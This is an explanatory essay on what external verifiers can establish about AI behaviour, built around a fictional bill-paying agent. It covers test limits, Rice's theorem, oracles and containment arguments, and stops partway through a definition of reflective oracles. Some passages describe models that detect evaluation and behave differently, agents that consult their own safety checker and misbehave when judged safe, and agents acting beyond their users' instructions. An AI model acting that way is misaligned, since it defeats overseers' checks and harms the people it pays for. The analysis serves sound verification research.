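# What External Verifiers Can Establish About AI System Behaviour

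## What it means to verify a claim about behaviour

Verifying an AI system means finding out whether a specific claim about it is true. A verifier is a person, procedure or program that accepts or rejects such a claim. An external verifier is neither part of the system nor under its developer's control. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, classified verifiers into kinds that include individual experts, communities of experts, proof-checking software, and oracles, which are imagined devices that correctly answer every question of one fixed kind. Verifiers also include auditors who review company documents, suites of automated tests, and language models that grade another model's work. Verifiers differ in which claims they can settle and with how much certainty.

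### The payments agent and four claims about it

Suppose a company uses an AI agent (a system that acts through other software, rather than only producing text like a chatbot) to pay its bills. The agent reads incoming invoices, looks for an approval in the company's records and instructs the bank. It must never send money without a recorded approval. But it may have a fault: when a new invoice has the same number as one approved last year, the agent matches the new invoice to the old approval and pays. Invoice numbers coincide in this way about once in a million invoices, and nobody knows whether the agent has the fault.

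The agent is fictional, but reports about real agents raise the same worry. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* relayed an Axios report in which unnamed bank sources described agents that seemed to act independently of their users' instructions.

People can make four quite different claims about the payments agent:

- The existence claim: a failure exists. On at least one input, the agent sends money without a recorded approval.
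- The rate claim: failures are rarer than some number p on a stated distribution of inputs. For example, if invoices arrive in the same mix as last year, fewer than one in 100,000 leads to an unapproved payment.
- The universal claim: no input ever causes a failure.
- The process claim: the developer follows the procedure it describes, for example that two engineers review every change to the agent before release.

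The existence claim is true exactly when the universal claim is false. A single observed failure, such as one transfer for an invoice with nothing on file, therefore proves the existence claim and refutes the universal claim for that version of the agent. Passing tests can't prove the universal claim. An agent that handles 10,000 test invoices correctly may be faultless, or it may have a fault that appears only when a number is reused, which never happened in the test. If a fault affects one invoice in a million, a test of 10,000 random invoices will miss it about 99% of the time. A longer test makes an undetected fault less likely but can't rule it out, because for any finite list of invoices, some possible agent handles every invoice on the list correctly and fails on another.

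The computer scientist Dijkstra famously wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a piece of hardware at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. The number of possible pairs is finite, 2<sup>54</sup>, but testing them all at some tens of microseconds per multiplication would take more than 10,000 years.

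The remark has an exception. Tests do prove correctness when the inputs are few enough to try every one, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains. The payments agent has far too many inputs for that. An invoice with a 200-character free-text field, using only lower-case letters and spaces, already has more than 10<sup>286</sup> possible versions. Unlike Dijkstra's multiplier, the agent may also treat the same input differently each time. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that AI outputs are typically non-deterministic, so the agent may correctly refuse an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. Unless the tester also controls the source of the randomness, passing a test once does not show that the agent will handle even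 that same input correctly again.

All of this applies when the verifier can only give the system inputs and watch what it does. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to take the mechanism's internal structure into account. Suppose that the payments agent cannot reach the bank directly, and every transfer passes through twenty lines of ordinary code that look up the approval and stop the transfer if they find none. Someone who reads those lines and confirms that there is no other route to the bank may be able to prove the universal claim without running any tests.

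The rate claim differs from both. One failure need not refute it, since one bad payment in a million is compatible with a limit of one in 100,000. Passed tests support it to a degree that depends on how many there are and how the tester chose them. But the claim covers only its stated distribution. A fraudster who learns about the reused invoice numbers will send one every day, and their rarity in last year's post will then offer no protection.

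The process claim concerns people and records, so the evidence for it is change logs, meeting minutes and interviews with staff. One unreviewed change refutes the claim that two engineers review every change. But settling the process claim does not settle the other three. Two careful engineers may both overlook the reused number, and a developer that skips its own reviews may still have shipped a faultless agent by luck.

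### Behaviour, structure and the specification

A behavioural property, such as "never sends money without a recorded approval", depends only on what the agent does on its inputs. If two agents always respond alike, either both have the property or neither does, even if one is a neural network and the other is a thousand lines of hand-written rules. "Contains a line that looks up the approval" is a structural property, which a reader of the code can check in a minute. But it guarantees little by itself, because the agent might look up the approval and then ignore the result. Behavioural properties are the ones people care about, but they are much harder to check, and no algorithm can decide a non-trivial one correctly for every program.

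A verifier also needs a specification, which is an exact statement of the behaviour to check. The rule for the payments agent leaves open whether an approval for £900 covers an invoice for £905, whether the approval remains valid if the supplier's bank details change, and whether a manager can approve all bills from one supplier in advance. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* describes a similar problem with real payments, where agents pay within parameters their users set beforehand, which leaves room for dispute over whether a user authorised a particular payment. Under the US rules on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, a transfer counts as authorised if the consumer handed over the credentials, even when the agent went beyond what the consumer intended, so a payment can meet the legal specification but violate the customer's. AP2, a protocol for payments by AI agents, is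 meant to narrow this gap with signed "mandates" that give a merchant cryptographic proof of the agent's authority to make a purchase.

A specification can be precise and still rule out no programs. In formal verification, where software checks a mathematical proof about a program, a specification usually has two parts: a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the results. A program meets the specification if Q holds after every run that starts with P true. *VerusEval* (2026), a paper on specifications written by language models, points out that every program passes if P can never be true or Q can never be false.

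Claims about the payments agent can have the same problem in less obvious ways. The claim that every payment has an entry in the approvals table is worthless if the agent can write to the table. An agent that never pays anyone satisfies the original rule, so the company also needs a clause requiring the agent to pay approved invoices. Claims about process can be just as uninformative. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, gives the example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before deployment. An auditor could confirm this, but the public would learn almost nothing from it.

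### Soundness, completeness and the two error rates

A verifier can err by accepting a false claim or by rejecting a true one. It is sound if it never accepts a false claim, or accepts one only with a stated small probability. It is complete if it accepts every true claim, or accepts each one with a stated high probability. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a paper on training models to write provably correct code, defines the error-free versions using the set Y of programs that are acceptable and the set Z of programs that the verifier accepts. The verifier is sound if Z is a subset of Y, and complete if Y is a subset of Z.

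A verifier can easily be perfectly sound by rejecting every payments agent, or perfectly complete by accepting every one. The interesting verifiers fall short on at least one of the two. A test suite of 10,000 invoices, used to verify the universal claim, is complete if the tests contain no mistakes, because an agent that never fails will pass them all. It is unsound because the agent with the reused-number fault will probably pass too. *Propose, Solve, Verify* gives a smaller example, in which the only test of a program for recognising prime numbers is that it answers "true" for 3. A program that just checks whether its input equals 3 will pass.

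A verifier might accept an agent only on a proof that every route to the bank runs through the approval check. Such a verifier is sound if the proofs it accepts are correct, but it will reject an agent that never misbehaves if nobody has found a proof for it. Its soundness also covers only the specification as written and depends on the proof-checking software and whatever else the check relies on. Yampolskiy argues more generally that trust in a proof can be no stronger than trust in the verifier that checked it.

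Papers in neighbouring fields also apply the words "soundness" and "completeness" to specifications, but they disagree on what the words mean. In *SpecRL* (2026), a specification is sound if it allows everything that the program does. *VerusEval* calls that completeness and uses "soundness" for the reverse. Readers therefore need to check the definition before drawing any conclusion from a claim that a specification is sound.

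Many verifiers come with no guarantee that their acceptances or rejections are right, but two rates can describe their record of mistakes. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong or unsafe items that the verifier accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of correct or safe items that it rejects. Suppose that a separate program reviews each payment that the agent proposes. In a batch of 10,000 proposals, 9,990 have an approval on file and 10 do not. The reviewer accepts 2 of the 10 unapproved payments, a false acceptance rate of 20%, and blocks 100 of the 9,990 approved ones, a false rejection rate of about 1%. Its overall accuracy is 99%, which is lower than the 99.9% that a reviewer would reach by accepting every payment.

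Error rates are closely related to completeness and soundness. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study in which one language model checks another's answers, treats a spurious rejection as a violation of completeness and the acceptance of a flawed argument as a violation of soundness. But an error rate is an average over some collection of items, while soundness is a bound that holds for each false claim separately, including one that a dishonest party selected because the verifier is weak on it. A reviewer that accepts only one in a thousand unapproved payments from an ordinary batch may still accept a certain kind of forgery every time.

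### What "external" adds, and what it costs

The developer of the payments agent can verify claims about it, and in a sense the agent can too, since it may write "approval found" in its log before each transfer. An outsider's verdict is worth more because the outsider can compare the bank's ledger with the approvals file directly, without relying on the agent's own account, and does not earn money when the answer is yes. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, accepts part of this argument, writing that third-party assessments may add independence of method, supplement the developer's expertise and build confidence in its safety claims.

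Verifiers who are independent of a company often have less information about its systems. As Brundage and colleagues note, company statements may draw on extensive inside access but lack credibility, while third parties may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack the access to assess risk properly. The payments agent's engineers may have an old bug report about duplicate invoice numbers, but an outsider with a test account has never seen it and has no particular reason to try one. A verifier's access can range from inputs and outputs alone to the model's full internals, and this affects which claims the verifier can check.

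Evaluators also often have little time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological capabilities, five business days with the Astra model before its release, but SecureBio received four. A voluntary standard among evaluators holds that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Evaluators may also not be fully independent of developers. METR, another nonprofit evaluator, has disclosed that relying on developers for access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

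### Evaluation, monitoring and the reading of a certificate

Brundage and colleagues use "verification" only for confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system. Much of what evaluators do is not verification in this strict sense. Someone who runs the payments agent on a thousand invoices and finds that it handles 97% correctly has evaluated it. The result becomes evidence for verification once there is a claim it can support or contradict, such as "at least 95% on invoices of this type". It is better to set the threshold before the test, because a threshold chosen afterwards can be set just below the score.

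Monitoring means measuring a system's behaviour after it has gone into use. Rao and colleagues give two reasons for it. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently at other times. For the payments agent, monitoring might be a nightly comparison of the bank's ledger with the approvals file. This would catch the reused-number fault on the day it first occurred, but only after the money had gone. A year of comparisons without a discrepancy would still show only that the agent had passed many checks, though on real invoices rather than a tester's guess at them.

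Verification often ends in a certificate, a written statement that the verifier accepted the claim. Suppose that the one for the payments agent reads "passed independent safety testing". Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, hold that a claim about robustness has to name the system, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions and the criterion for acceptance. The wording on this certificate supplies none of them. Four questions recover what is missing:

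- Which claim? "Passed testing" might stand for a rate claim on last year's invoices. Customers will probably read it as the universal claim.
- About which system? The developer may have changed the model, its instructions or the software around it since the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks.
- On which assumptions? The verdict may depend on new invoices resembling the old ones, on nobody tampering with the approvals file, or on the test account behaving like the live one.
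- With what chance of error? For a random sample of invoices, the tester can calculate it. For a reviewer program, someone has to measure the two error rates on cases with known answers. For a proof, it is the chance that the checking software is faulty or that one of the assumptions is false.

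## Why no algorithm can verify every program

No program can determine, for every possible payments agent, whether that agent can ever send money without a recorded approval. This limit applies to all software, not just AI, and mathematicians have known about it since the mid-twentieth century. There is more dispute about how much it restricts real verifiers, because the proof concerns all possible programs and a verifier usually has to check only one.

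### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program M will finish or run for ever on a given input w. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every M and w. If such an algorithm, H, existed, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping for ever if H predicts that the program halts and stopping if H predicts that it runs for ever. When D is given its own text, H's prediction about D is therefore wrong. This contradicts the assumption that H works for every program and input, so H cannot exist.

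The halting problem is therefore undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly answer yes or no in every case. Particular cases can still be settled. For example, a program whose only instruction is "return 0" clearly halts.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to almost everything else a program does. A program computes a partial function, which gives an output for each input on which the program halts and is undefined elsewhere. A property of these functions is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial property of the function a program computes is undecidable. "Never orders an unapproved payment" is one such property, since an agent that does nothing has it and an agent that pays everyone lacks it. "Accepts exactly one password" is another. The theorem does not cover structural properties, such as whether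 the program has fewer than 100 lines.

A more intelligent verifier would probably not escape this limit. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that any machine that obeys the laws of physics can compute only what a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can. This is the physical Church–Turing thesis, which has wide support but is not a theorem.

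### How a perfect checker of agents would solve the halting problem

Suppose that a company sells a perfect checker for the payments rule. Take any program M and any input w, and build an agent that does the following whenever an invoice arrives:

1. It ignores the invoice and runs M on w, with no connection to the bank.
2. If that run finishes, it pays £100 to an account with no approval on file.

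If M halts on w, every invoice leads to an unapproved payment. If M never halts on w, the agent never reaches step 2. The agent is therefore safe exactly when M runs forever on w. Anyone can write this agent in a few lines for any M and w, so a perfect checker could be used to solve the halting problem. No algorithm can solve that problem, so no perfect checker exists. Rejecting every agent that looks this odd doesn't help, because the rejection is wrong whenever M runs forever.

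Rice's theorem follows in the same way. If a program that never halts on any input lacks the property, we can choose a program q that has it and build a new program that runs M on w and then does whatever q does. The new program has the property exactly when M halts on w. If the program that never halts has the property, we choose a q that lacks it, and the new program lacks the property exactly when M halts on w. The payments agent is an example of this second case.

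*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same construction, with harm to humans in place of the forbidden payment. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D harms humans. It concludes from this that no algorithm can contain a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human) by stopping it exactly when it would do harm.

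The conclusion about containment also assumes that the superintelligence can simulate any program and that at least one of its possible operations harms humans. This moves the difficulty from the program to its input, because the superintelligence may be one fixed program but might receive any M and w. If it will run any program it receives and then do harm, some input makes it do harm, so it is not safe on every input. However, no algorithm can determine, for every input, whether that input is dangerous.

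Rice's theorem is about programs that take an input, compute and stop, but the payments agent runs until the company turns it off. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, proved a version for machines of this kind. Their robots sense and act in an endless cycle, executing a bounded number of instructions each time. They reach the same contradiction with a robot that simulates M on w in the background, a few steps per cycle, and starts violating the property if M halts. The result requires the robot to have unlimited memory or be able to hand the simulation to an outside computer. The property must also meet a mild condition, roughly that nothing the robot did earlier can cancel a later violation.

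### Why a search can find violations but cannot confirm safety

A tester with unlimited time can find any unapproved payment that the agent would make. At stage 1 the tester simulates the agent on the first possible invoice for one step, at stage 2 on the first two invoices for two steps each, and so on. If the agent makes an unapproved payment on the 5,000th invoice after 80,000 steps, the search finds it by stage 80,000. The limit on steps keeps the search from getting stuck on an invoice that the agent never finishes processing. But if the agent never makes an unapproved payment, the search never ends, and the tester can never tell whether a later stage would find one.

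No procedure can stop and report "safe" for every safe agent and never do so for an unsafe one. If such a procedure existed, it could be run alongside the search for violations, which stops for every unsafe agent. One of the two would always stop, so together they would correctly classify every agent as safe or unsafe, which no algorithm can do.

Mathematical proof has the same limit. Given a fixed set of axioms that imply no false statements about agents, a computer can list every proof from them, one after another. If every safe agent had a proof of its safety, the computer could confirm every safe agent, and no unsafe one, by waiting for its proof to appear. No procedure can do this, so some safe agents have no proof of safety from these axioms. This result is closely related to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931). The theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms that a computer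 can list, and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Gödel's theorem to AI in this way and concludes that a verifier working within one fixed formal framework must either miss some safe systems or issue false certificates. Stronger axioms would cover some of the missed systems, but never all of them.

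The search works for unapproved payments because each one happens after a finite number of steps. It doesn't work for the rule that the agent must eventually pay every approved invoice, because the payment might still come however long the tester has waited.

### Programs that consult their verifier

Turing's program D defeats H by running it and then doing the opposite of what H predicts. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI model that does the same to a safety checker. The model contains a copy of the checker, runs it on the model's own code, and misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned".

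Wiedermann and van Leeuwen applied a similar idea to verifiers that can test a robot as well as read its program. The verifier chooses the situations the robot meets, watches it for a finite time and then answers yes or no. The robot is built to violate the property after a "yes" and to behave well after a "no", so either answer is wrong. This holds even if the verifier is not an algorithm, and the robot does not need unlimited memory. But they assume that the robot can see the verdict, so their proof does not cover a verifier that keeps it secret. They also assume that the verifier would give the same answer whichever test it chose.

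In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) treated the AI system itself as the verifier and proved that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". A system is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

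In the simplest version of the proof, the AI system A has to say whether programs always halt. One program runs A on the program's own code, loops forever if A answers that it always halts, and otherwise stops. If A is safe, it cannot give that answer, because the program would then loop forever and the answer would be false, so the program stops. An outsider who assumes that A is safe can use this reasoning to prove that the program halts, although A can never report this. The theorem therefore limits what A can answer about other programs, not what outsiders can verify about A. But the outsider's proof assumes that A is safe, which the theorem does not help to establish.

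### From Rice's theorem to "AI safety cannot be verified"

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites several of these results in arguing that nobody can guarantee an AI system's alignment (its agreement with human intentions or values) across open-ended conditions of use. Großmann accepts that they are worst-case results and do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify. An argument that goes all the way from Rice's theorem to the claim that nobody can verify the safety of an AI system needs four premises:

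- The verifier has to handle arbitrary programs.
- The programs have unlimited memory, or can receive inputs of unlimited length.
- The answer has to be exactly right in every case.
- The verifier receives a finished program and cannot demand one that its makers designed to be provable.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, rejects the premise about arbitrary programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers likewise want to know about particular programs, and CSER points out that it takes deliberate effort to write one whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. The word "undecidable" does not apply to a single yes-or-no question about a single agent, because one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" gives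 the right answer, although people may not know which.

A particular program can still be impossible to verify using the standard axioms of mathematics. Imagine an agent that works through every proof from those axioms and makes an unapproved payment if it finds a contradiction. The agent is safe if and only if the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, nobody can prove this from the axioms unless they are inconsistent. Nobody would build such an agent to pay bills, but Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would be general enough to run any program, including this one. CSER responds that the superintelligence's designers could stop it from running arbitrary subroutines. Agents that write and execute their own code are closer to what Alfonseca and colleagues have in mind than a bill-paying agent with a fixed list of actions.

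Fox disputes the argument even for arbitrary machines, concluding that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being contained or moral. Deciding such traits may therefore be possible. However, the construction with M and w directly rules out a perfect checker for the payments rule.

Verifiers can also drop the demand for an exact answer in every case. A checker that may answer "don't know" can be perfectly sound, like a verifier that accepts an agent only when it has a proof. By Rice's theorem, any such checker leaves infinitely many programs undecided. If it left only finitely many, adding a list of their correct answers would produce the exact checker that the theorem rules out. But the theorem doesn't establish whether the agents people actually build are among the undecided programs.

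A verifier can also accept some chance of error. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate could be arbitrarily small, though never zero. Großmann replies that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. If the payments agent handles 50 million invoices a year and makes one unapproved payment per million, it will make about 50 unapproved payments a year. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does, which computability theory cannot determine.

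Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the system's size. Part of the proof relies on a fast verifier having time for only a limited number of test inputs. An aligned and a misaligned system may behave identically on all of them, in which case the verifier must treat the two alike.

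Agarwal illustrates this with classifiers that have one parameter, θ, and output 1 for inputs above θ and 0 otherwise. A classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 agree on every input except those between 0.04 and 0.06, so a tester who never tries an input in that range can't tell them apart. But a tester who knows the limit would try 0.05, and someone who can read the parameter needs no tests. The proof therefore applies to verifiers with black-box access, and is more convincing for complicated systems, where a tester doesn't know which inputs to try.

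The impossibility result assumes that the verifier must take the program as it comes, but a customer can refuse any payments agent that comes without a proof of safety. Melo and colleagues recommend designing systems to come with such proofs. Developers can build infinitely many provably aligned systems from a finite set of components with proven properties, by combining them in ways that preserve those properties. A commenter in the forum thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* gives the example of Coq, a language whose type checker accepts only programs that are certain to halt. As a result, some programs that do halt cannot be written in such a language.

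Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restricted programs could ever be useful enough, since people would want a superintelligence to work on problems such as epidemics and climate change. Melo and colleagues describe a method that places few restrictions on the AI model itself. A separate function judges each of the model's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The model can be as complicated as its developers like, as long as it always stops and gives an output. The twenty lines of code between the payments agent and the bank work this way. The method works only if someone can write the judging function. Checking that a payment has an approval on file takes one lookup, but nobody knows how to write a function that checks whether a piece of advice will harm anyone.

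### Real computers are finite

Every real computer has limited memory. A deterministic program with b bits of memory and no new input has at most 2<sup>b</sup> possible states. After that many steps, it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will loop forever. So the halting problem is decidable for such programs. Agarwal accepts that Rice's theorem does not strictly cover today's language models, which have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision.

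Melo and colleagues work this out for neural networks that pass their input through a fixed series of layers. These networks always halt. If the input has exactly L bits, a verifier can try all 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs and check every output. The fixed input length is essential because guaranteed halting alone does not make other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues sometimes write as if it did. For example, an agent could respond to invoice number n by running M on w for n steps and making an unapproved payment only if M has halted by then. This agent finishes processing every invoice. But if invoice numbers have no upper limit, it is safe exactly when M never halts, so no algorithm can check all agents of this kind.

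Decidable problems can still be impractical to solve because there may be far too many inputs to try, as with the payments agent's invoices. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems so that a verifier faces about 2<sup>80</sup> cases rather than the 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> states of a one-megabit memory. Some methods are more efficient than trying every input, but checking even simple properties of common networks is NP-complete. Großmann cites a worse result for one class of transformers, the type of network behind language models. Verifying simple properties of them is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an exponentially growing amount of memory. These results describe how the work can grow in the worst case as problems get larger, so a particular network and specification may still be easy to check.

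Melo and colleagues offer another reply to the point about finite memory. Checking one computer exhaustively takes a much bigger computer, which itself needs a still bigger one to check it, and so on without end. This is a problem only if every machine must be checked exhaustively. A large computer can run a short checking program that people may be able to prove correct by hand.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that finiteness does not remove this limit, citing a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem concerns statements about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them, such as the complete record of a program's run from start to halt. For any program M, one can write a statement that is true of exactly those finite structures that describe a halting run of M. The negation of this statement is true of every finite structure exactly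 when M never halts. So no algorithm can decide which statements are true of all finite structures, or even list all such statements.

This theorem covers all finite structures, of any size. For one given structure, a computer can check any such statement by going through the possibilities, as Gumbau Mezquita agrees. The theorem would matter to someone who wanted to certify the payments agent for every possible computer, however large, but it does not rule out certifying the agent on the company's own server. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a guarantee for one configuration is not enough, because an AI system that modifies itself might change into another. But if the system stays on the same server, every configuration it can reach is one of that server's finitely many states. Checking them all may be completely impractical, but Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not show that it is impossible.

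### Self-modification and chains of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita also proves a theorem about systems that rewrite themselves, representing self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version. Under certain conditions on the rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version has the same status as the current one, meaning both are safe or both are unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "the next version has the same status".

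The theorem is about all programs, so the objection about arbitrary programs applies to it too. An example in Gumbau Mezquita's paper contradicts the paper's stronger conclusion that, even when the current version is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. In the example, "safe" means halting on every input, and the rule turns every program into one that runs forever on all inputs except 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The theorem holds in this example only because no algorithm can decide whether the current version is safe, but the stronger conclusion assumes that the current version's safety is already known.

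A weaker claim does hold. No algorithm can decide, for every agent that is safe today and every possible update rule, whether the next version will be safe, because an update might install the agent that runs M on w and then makes an unapproved payment. But the company does not have to allow every update. If the agent may rewrite anything except the twenty lines of code between it and the bank, it can keep changing indefinitely without breaking the payments rule, and one proof covers all its future versions. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem does not apply when permitted changes are restricted like this, but thinks the restriction sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. The company could also hold back each new version until someone has checked it, though this would delay updates.

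Another theorem in the same paper concerns chains of supervisors, in which a second AI system checks the first, a third checks the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no such chain can provide a guarantee, because the supervisor at the top is always unverified. The theorem assumes that every supervisor modifies itself in a way that can destroy its safety, so it does not cover a supervisor whose code never changes. Somebody still has to check that supervisor, but they only have to check one fixed program.

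The argument for making the supervisors so powerful is that a weaker one would have blind spots. Gumbau Mezquita proves this for supervisors that observe a system's behaviour on a limited set of inputs, for much the same reason that passing tests can't prove the universal claim. The argument doesn't hold for supervisors that can read code or control what the system can do. The twenty lines of code in front of the bank are far simpler than the agent, but they can stop every unapproved payment, provided the agent cannot get round them.

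## What a perfectly trusted oracle could decide

Many of the limits on verifying arbitrary programs come from the halting problem. To see which limits would remain if it were solved, we can imagine a box that takes the text of any ordinary program and its input and correctly answers, in one step, whether the program ever halts. With this box, a verifier could settle whether the payments agent ever makes an unapproved payment. The verifier still could not settle some other claims about the agent, and a customer would have no general way to check that a box on sale worked as advertised.

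Turing (1938) introduced the idea of an oracle in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, specifying little about it except that it "cannot be a machine". His o-machines, now called oracle machines, are ordinary computers that can also consult an oracle. When an o-machine enters a particular internal state, it submits a question to the oracle and then moves to one of two further states, depending on the answer.

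### One query for the payments rule

A tester with unlimited time could run a search for violations, S, that halts only if it finds an unapproved payment. The verifier asks the box whether S halts. If the answer is "never halts", no invoice leads to an unapproved payment, and the universal claim is true. If the answer is "halts", the agent has a fault.

For this to work, S has to try everything that could affect the agent, including earlier invoices, the approvals on file, the bank's replies and any random numbers. The agent can receive only a finite amount of this input before a given payment, so a program can list all the possible histories one by one, and the box's answer covers them all.

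A few more queries will locate a fault. The verifier asks whether any of the first 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on histories on the list leads to an unapproved payment, stopping when the answer is yes. It then repeatedly halves the remaining range until it finds the first faulty history. If that is number 5,000, the search takes 26 queries.

One query would even settle whether the agent that misbehaves only if it finds a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics is safe. If those axioms are consistent, nobody can prove from them that it is. An agent that rewrites itself is no harder to check, because S simulates the rewriting too. The box could also have settled Fermat's last theorem by determining whether a search for a counterexample ever halts. The theorem was still unproved when Turing mentioned it in his paper.

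### Claims that are one level harder

The query about S works because a computer can always recognise an unapproved payment once it has happened. Logicians classify claims by how many alternating "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃) phrases must come before a check that a computer can always complete (R in the table).

| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ<sub>1</sub> | ∃x R(x) | There is a history x that leads to an unapproved payment. |
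| Π<sub>1</sub> | ∀x R(x) | Every history x is free of unapproved payments. |
| Π<sub>2</sub> | ∀x ∃y R(x, y) | For every request x, there is a step y by which the agent has answered it. |
| Σ<sub>2</sub> | ∃x ∀y R(x, y) | There is a day x such that the agent makes no mistake on any later day y. |

The claim that the agent eventually answers every request is Π<sub>2</sub>. The claim that it makes only finitely many mistakes in total is Σ<sub>2</sub>, assuming that it makes finitely many each day and that a fixed program generates its invoices. These four levels are the bottom of the arithmetical hierarchy, in which each further alternation of quantifiers adds a level.

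A claim may look harder than it is, because its level depends on its simplest equivalent form, which may not have been found yet. Turing expressed the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, in the form "for each T there is an M", which is Π<sub>2</sub>. Mathematicians have since found an equivalent Π<sub>1</sub> statement, so a single halting query would decide it.

The box can settle the Π<sub>2</sub> example for one request at a time, since "does the agent ever answer request 17?" is a halting question. The verifier could therefore write a program T that queries the box about each request in turn and halts when it reaches one that the agent never answers. The agent answers every request exactly when T runs forever. But the verifier can't use the box to decide whether T halts, because the box only handles ordinary programs and T queries the box.

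### Programs that consult their own oracle

Even with access to the box, no program can decide, for every program that consults the box, whether that program halts. The proof is Turing's diagonal argument again. If a program G could do it, we could write a program D that does the opposite of what G predicts about D. D consults the box only through G, so D is one of the programs that G must handle, but G's prediction about it is wrong. Turing gave a version of this proof for his o-machines.

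An agent that can query its own perfect verifier can defeat it in the same way, by doing the opposite of the verdict. So a box that correctly classifies every payments agent, including agents that can query it, cannot exist even as a thought experiment. By contrast, a halting box that gives the right answer for every ordinary program involves no contradiction, although no algorithm can do its job.

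One way to avoid this problem is to keep the box where the agent cannot reach it. Another is to imagine a stronger box that answers halting questions about programs that use the halting box. The stronger box could determine whether T halts, and therefore whether the agent answers every request. Turing's oracle was already this strong, because he allowed it to answer any question of the form "for every x, is there a y?" Each oracle still leaves a harder halting problem for the machines that use it, and *On the Possible Computational Power of the Human Mind* (Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz, 2007) describes the endless hierarchy that results.

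The following construction shows that the verifier cannot settle the Π<sub>2</sub> and Σ<sub>2</sub> examples with the halting box, even by a cleverer method than T. For any program P that consults the box, we can build an ordinary agent without the box. On day s, the agent simulates P for s steps. Whenever P would consult the box about some program, the agent guesses "halts" if that program halts within s steps, and "never halts" otherwise. The agent then deliberately makes a mistake, unless the simulated P halted and its questions and the guessed answers all matched those of the day before.

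If P halts, it asks only finitely many questions. The guesses about those questions are all correct from some day on, so the mistakes stop. Conversely, if the mistakes stop, the same guesses stay in place for ever. Those guesses must be right, because a wrong guess of "never halts" would change once s was large enough. So the simulated run is the real one, and P halts. Anyone who could decide whether such agents make only finitely many mistakes could therefore decide whether P halts, which is impossible even with the halting box.

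The Π<sub>2</sub> example follows from the same construction. We can build another agent that answers request n only when it finds a day after day n on which the mistake-making agent errs. The new agent answers every request exactly when the mistakes never stop, which is exactly when P runs forever.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an oracle that can answer questions about programs that consult it. Their motive was a problem in game theory. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices is consistent, because the loser would have foreseen the result and switched. A halting oracle does not help, because a machine with one cannot in general predict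 another machine with one.

A reflective oracle takes a program M, which may flip coins and consult the oracle, and a probability p. It returns 1 or 0 according to three rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle returns 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle returns 0.
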